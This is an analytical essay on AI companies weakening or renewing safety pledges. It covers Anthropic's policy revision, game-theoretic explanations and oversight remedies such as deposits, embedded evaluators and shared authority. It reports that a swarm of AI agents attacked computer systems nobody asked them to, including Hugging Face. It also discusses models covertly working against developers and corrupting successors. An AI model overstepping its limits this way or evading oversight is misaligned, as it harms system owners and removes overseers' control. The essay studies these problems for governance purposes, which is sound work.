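Anthropic gave many more reasons for its best-known retreat from a promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic said this would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

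Anthropic's promise to pause had been weakening for some time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic in 2023 reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still believed the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

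Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for the change. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

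However, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do, not what a rival had just done. This is a little closer to unraveling than to a plain reaction to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in the post announcing the change. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have helped, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also done little, and some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. Williams and Freund also report the argument that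 the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting it had reached a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

Outsiders can check several of these reasons, which supports the honest-revision explanation. Anthropic's choice of which promises to keep is harder to interpret. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons but dropped firm commitments about future models, including security good enough to stop hostile states from stealing them. A final-period effect should weaken the promises that fall due last. But those promises were also the most expensive and least understood, so Anthropic would have dropped them first under any of the three explanations.

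In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also made a new promise to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. A company in that position would be about as close to a decisive move as any company could be. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. An opportunist might still make this promise, since Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, but a company that wanted to avoid constraints in the final period could have left it out.

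Anthropic lost some of its standing over the change. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to see the change more positively. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that leaves promises in place that it won't follow. We would expect a company that revised its policy honestly to accept this loss of trust, but an opportunistic company would accept it too if a pause would have hurt it more.

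Anthropic is also revising its policy more often. Anthropic's list of versions and the policy's change log show one version in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and four in the first five months of 2026. But these counts include small edits, and a policy about a technology that changes faster will need more revisions.

### Four companies move the same way

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Some of them had made the pledges conditional on what competitors did.

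The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views may have lowered the grades, the best of which was Anthropic's C+. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

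Four companies retreated within the same few years, possibly because timelines had shortened for all of them. But the timing is weaker evidence of a common cause than it would be if the four cases were independent. Many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that others would treat its retreat as an excuse for their own.

The index also shows that the same four companies gradually abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence contracts. Employees, customers and voters can punish a company for this immediately, so an approaching endpoint should have had little effect on the decision. Ordinary commercial and political pressure was evidently enough to make the companies break these promises, and we don't need a second cause to explain why they also broke their promises to pause.

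### New promises as the pace picked up

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of the same companies began to promise more restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

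Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, but the other two depend on rivals and governments. Amodei said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so he saw no good use for the extra time.

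*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what followed. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer, backed the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after the essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could take over its own development. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. He still opposes a complete halt, but wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing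 that safe AI was possible, "we would stop".

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman would loosen those limits as safety methods improve and require companies to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check on companies, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the statement amounted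 to having no limits.

The order of events doesn't fit a simple final-period effect, in which promises weaken as timelines shorten. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after a year in which the AI Futures Project had lengthened some of its forecasts, and the calls for restraint came after a summer of faster progress. However, leaders' own timelines had been short all along. Companies can also make promises freely when breaking them carries no penalty, so we can't infer much from how many they make.

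Competitive pressure explains the combination more easily. A company that fears falling behind will give up promises that bind it alone and ask for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's February policy already makes this distinction, and Williams and Freund argued at the time that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei did roughly that in his November essay.

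Some of the restraint was real and put the companies at a disadvantage. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to VandeHei and Allen. At the pace METR estimated, six weeks brings about as much progress as 11 weeks did at the earlier rate. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same, which is hard to explain by competition alone. But a company also has selfish reasons not to train a model it can't control.

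### Critics on both sides

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks outside monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

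Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair. The September essay already called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and in November Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure everyone complied. Karpf is right that Anthropic can revise its voluntary promises, as it did in February.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has the opposite worry. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would set rules large companies could afford and smaller ones couldn't. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big lab can spread over one family of models but a business with a small custom model cannot. Anthropic had said in its February policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Safety advocates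 reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when users can download them and remove their safeguards.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also answered the companies' first appeal, telling the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He prefers product liability to a system of government approval. The companies say they cannot safely slow down alone, so his answer leaves each of them waiting for the others. Liability also works only if a court can still make a company pay after the harm, which is in doubt at an endpoint.

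Other critics compare the companies' words with their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios reported the company's side, which is that OpenAI was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. That counts in its favour but doesn't answer the charge about audits. If the charge is accurate, it is evidence against the idea that OpenAI resists only rules that bind it alone, because a state law would have bound its competitors too.

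### How far the record can take us

Growing secrecy ought to be the clearest sign of a final-period effect, but it is hard to measure and also has innocent causes. OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less research. Anthropic now publishes more about its risks than it used to, although it redacts parts of the reports and needs outside review only in narrow circumstances. Caution can also widen the gap between what insiders and the public know, because the public can't examine a model that a company holds back. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful models are no longer safe to release.

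Employees have at least been able to speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him but added that he thought the company was trying its best. Leaders preparing a secret last round would have good reason to prevent such exchanges.

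The pledges are even weaker evidence about character than about causes, because committed leaders and opportunists would both make them, just as both types behave alike when they pool in the trust game. A six-week delay is better evidence than an essay, but an opportunist waiting for a large enough prize would accept such a delay too. The record can be explained without assuming that any of these leaders has a hidden plan.

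The evidence is weak, as a small calculation shows. Suppose we start by giving each of the three explanations an equal chance of being the main cause. We then judge that the record had an 80% chance of turning out as it did under competitive pressure, 60% under a final-period effect and 50% under honest revision. These numbers are illustrative, but they fairly clearly favor competition. Our confidence would move from 33% in each explanation to 42% in competitive pressure, 32% in a final-period effect and 26% in honest revision. Evidence from a handful of companies that watch and copy one another over three years can't move it much further, and the causes may well have worked together.

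OpenAI's charter clause and Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead would be much better tests, because keeping either could mean giving up a great deal shortly before transformative AI. It isn't clear that the conditions for either promise have been met. If they are, outsiders may find out whether the company will keep its promise only when it is too late to respond.

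## Ways to keep restraint alive in the last round

Partners who can't tell how a leader would act in a last round can still change what the leader would gain from betraying them there. An approaching endpoint makes a decisive move more tempting by shrinking L, the punishment for failure, and V, the value of good standing. Partners can respond in four ways:

- add a cost that the leader pays within the last round, such as a forfeited deposit
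- lower p, the chance of success, by making the move harder to hide or carry out
- blur or remove the endpoint, so that V and L stay large
- give several people a say, so that one person's calculation isn't enough

Making the endpoint uncertain looks least promising for AI companies. Their leaders see unreleased models before anyone else does, so the uncertainty would mislead their partners more than it would mislead the leaders. Removing the endpoint means making sure that courts, rivals and governments can still respond after transformative AI arrives. The companies' pledges to slow down might help, but no company can do this alone.

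### Bonds and deferred pay

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a way to keep police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. Each new officer would hand over a bond as large as the temptation. The employer would pay interest on it as extra salary and return it as a pension when the officer retired. An officer dismissed for corruption would lose the bond, so taking a bribe would risk a large penalty even on the last day at work.

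The bond has to be larger if some abuses go unnoticed. An employer who catches half of them needs a bond worth more than twice the temptation, and one who catches a tenth needs more than ten times.

Few employees can afford a large bond. In 1979, Edward Lazear described an alternative in which a firm pays people less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. The pay they are still owed then works like a bond. But the firm could save money by dismissing people just before their well-paid years. A firm with a reputation to protect has reason not to do this, but a firm about to close may have no such reason.

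### A deposit in place of a future

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to repeated games with a known end. After each round, every player can deposit a sum with a neutral intermediary, who returns that player's total at the end unless the player was the first to break the agreement. Failing to pay counts as a breach, and the other players then stop cooperating. A player who breaks the agreement in the last round loses the deposit, which hurts just as losing future cooperation would have in an earlier round.

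Suppose that in each round of the trust game a leader gets 3 for honouring trust, 8 for abusing it and nothing if society withholds it. The temptation to abuse trust is then 8 − 3 = 5, and without a deposit, trust unravels. If the leader has deposited 6, to be returned only if they honour trust, doing so in the last round brings 3 + 6 = 9, which beats the 8 from abusing it. A deposit of 4 would bring only 7. At 5 the two choices are equal, so the deposit must be above 5 to give the leader a reason to stay honest.

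Salizzoni and colleagues prove the same minimum for the prisoner's dilemma. The stake must at least equal the last-round temptation, no matter how patient the players are or how long the game lasts.

Once society can trust the leader in the last round, the players have future cooperation to protect in every earlier round. Cooperation throughout becomes a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is still their best choice at every point in the game, even after someone has broken the agreement. Cooperation therefore doesn't depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. If players are patient and the game is long enough, deposits can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they would get in their worst single-round equilibrium. Two or three rounds were enough for most of the laboratory games that Salizzoni and colleagues checked.

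The deposit needn't cost much. Suppose the game has ten rounds, the discount factor is 0.95, and the leader can't deposit more in a round than they earn in it. Depositing 3 in round eight and 3 in round nine is enough. The leader gets the money back later, so the only cost is the delay, which is about 0.3 in present value. Locking up all 6 from the first round would cost about 2.2.

The intermediary must be able to see what the players do, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule, but the players don't have to bind themselves. For example, an AI company could deposit cash with a court-supervised trust and get it back after inspectors confirmed that it had tested its models as promised. That could work well when skipping a test would save the company less than it can afford to deposit.

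### Why no bond covers a decisive move

No deposit could be worth as much as lasting control over a country would be to someone who wanted it. If the deposit were shares in the leader's own company, it would at least grow in value if seizing control enriched the company, so the leader would have more to lose. But the threat of losing the shares can restrain the leader only while a court can still decide who owns them.

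The other problem is that whoever holds the bond must survive the leader's move. In the earlier case of a leader who thinks the end is near, V and L are each worth 1.9 years of standing and the prize is worth 100. If the leader is 90% sure of success and would lose the bond either way, a bond worth about 88 years of standing is enough to deter the attempt. If success would let the leader take the bond back, the leader loses it only by failing, so it has to be worth about 879 years, and no bond is large enough to deter a leader who is certain of success.

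A foreign bank might keep the money after a coup at home, but a leader who controls a country's factories, army and treasury may not care about losing it.

### Restraints that don't rely on later punishment

Other remedies are meant to prevent the move rather than punish it. They are useful only if they are in place early and the leader can't remove them.

| Remedy | What it binds | Who can remove it | When it must be in place |
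|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | What the company can hide | The company, unless the law requires them | Before it trains the systems a leader might misuse |
| Shared authority | Use and retraining of the most capable systems | Whoever appoints the people who must consent | Before one person can run those systems alone |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The systems that would carry out the plan | Anyone able to retrain or replace them | Before AI replaces the staff who might refuse |
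| Agreement with a state attorney general | Who controls the company | The company and the state together, or the state by not enforcing it | Early enough for a court to act |

### Evaluators inside the companies

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. This access could narrow the information gap that lets an opportunistic leader show restraint only until they learn, before outsiders do, that the last round is near.

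Suppose a leader thinks a decisive move has a 40% chance of working if evaluators don't notice it in time, and no chance if they do. When the final period is not in sight, the leader needs an overall chance of 32% to make the attempt worthwhile, so catching one plot in four is enough to deter it. That threshold falls to 4% when the final period is near, and evaluators would then have to catch about nine plots in ten.

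Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks, such as a misaligned model corrupting its successor, may arise while a company is using a model internally. The same argument applies to a leader who has one generation of AI make the next secretly loyal to them.

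Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees desks in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

A company can still withhold the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to tell readers about the redactions. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts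 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that evaluators can speak up, at least when the company isn't trying to stop them.

In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced its first four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

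The terms support that criticism. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week project whose access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A leader planning a decisive move would probably use one of those models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so the public would depend on that committee to act.

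Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage someone who wanted to report a superior. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project, and Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding.

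These projects also look for a different problem. Apollo is checking whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be doing what one of its developers intended. Apollo might still find traces of this loyalty in training data, but only if it thought to look for them.

Delayed disclosure is another difficulty. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but a leader whose plan takes three weeks could use the delay to finish carrying it out. Evaluators would need a way to warn someone outside the company immediately.

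### Requiring several people's consent

A company could require several people to approve certain uses of its most capable systems and any change to how those systems are trained. Suppose there are three approvers, and each independently has a 20% chance of going along with a betrayal. If all three must agree, the betrayal gets through 0.8% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, the company can't act on 27% of such requests. Requiring only two of the three to agree cuts the share of legitimate requests blocked to about 3% but lets about 10% of betrayals through.

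These figures assume the three people decide independently. If the leader chose all of them, their consent may add little to the leader's own. At least one should answer to someone outside the company.

Shared authority also has to apply to the person in charge. The US military doesn't let one person handle a nuclear weapon alone, yet the president can order its use without anyone's consent. Similarly, an AI company could require two engineers to approve each change to a model but still let its chief executive direct both engineers.

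AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would complement these checks. A leader who bypassed other people would still need AI systems to carry out the orders, and shared authority would stop any one person from retraining the systems to comply.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

An agreement with the state is harder for a company to drop than its own policies. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that helped clear the way for its restructuring. The memorandum left the nonprofit in control of the new for-profit company. It also required the nonprofit to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, and to add a director within a year who did not sit on the for-profit's board.

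*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, grades the company's first year under the agreement. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the new director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit only on its board, while the other nine also sit on the for-profit's. The critics conclude that OpenAI has met the minimum requirement but not its purpose. They also cite doubts about whether a few part-time directors can oversee safety properly.

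Nine directors who each hold two roles can still vote to stop a chief executive, and they have their own reputations and legal duties to protect. But investors expect them to make the for-profit succeed, and a chief executive's decisive move might at first look like a great success. Even a board that is willing to act may find its authority hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

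The state would take even longer to enforce the agreement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attorney general's office announced in early September that it was investigating. The agreement can therefore affect who is in charge before a last round, but the state could hardly enforce it during one.

### Cost, capture and the power of the state

These measures are expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Smaller developers couldn't match that, and a company that fears falling behind will resent anything that slows it down.

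The overseers may also come to depend on the companies they oversee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work while acknowledging that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its project, but it needs the company's permission to stay. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, though another evaluator might have accepted.

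Evaluators are also in a repeated game. Hoping to be invited back gives them a reason to be polite to the company, even if wanting the public to believe them is a reason to be frank. A law like the one Amodei proposed could protect frank evaluators if it stopped companies from choosing who evaluates them.

Giving the government these powers creates a different danger, because officials who could hold companies' deposits, place inspectors in their offices and halt their training runs would be in a strong position to make a decisive move themselves. AI that obeys the law would not stop them if they also controlled the law. Officials who kept forfeited deposits would also have a reason to find breaches. Salizzoni and colleagues allow the money to go to anyone except the player who broke the agreement, so it could go to a third party instead of the government.

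The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, so the worry that a government overseer could take over a company's systems is more than theoretical. California's attorney general is a safer overseer in one respect, because he answers to the state's voters and not to the president. Dividing oversight among state and federal officials, courts and independent evaluators would make it harder for any one of them to take over a company's systems, but it would also give the company's leader more time to act while they argued about who should step in.
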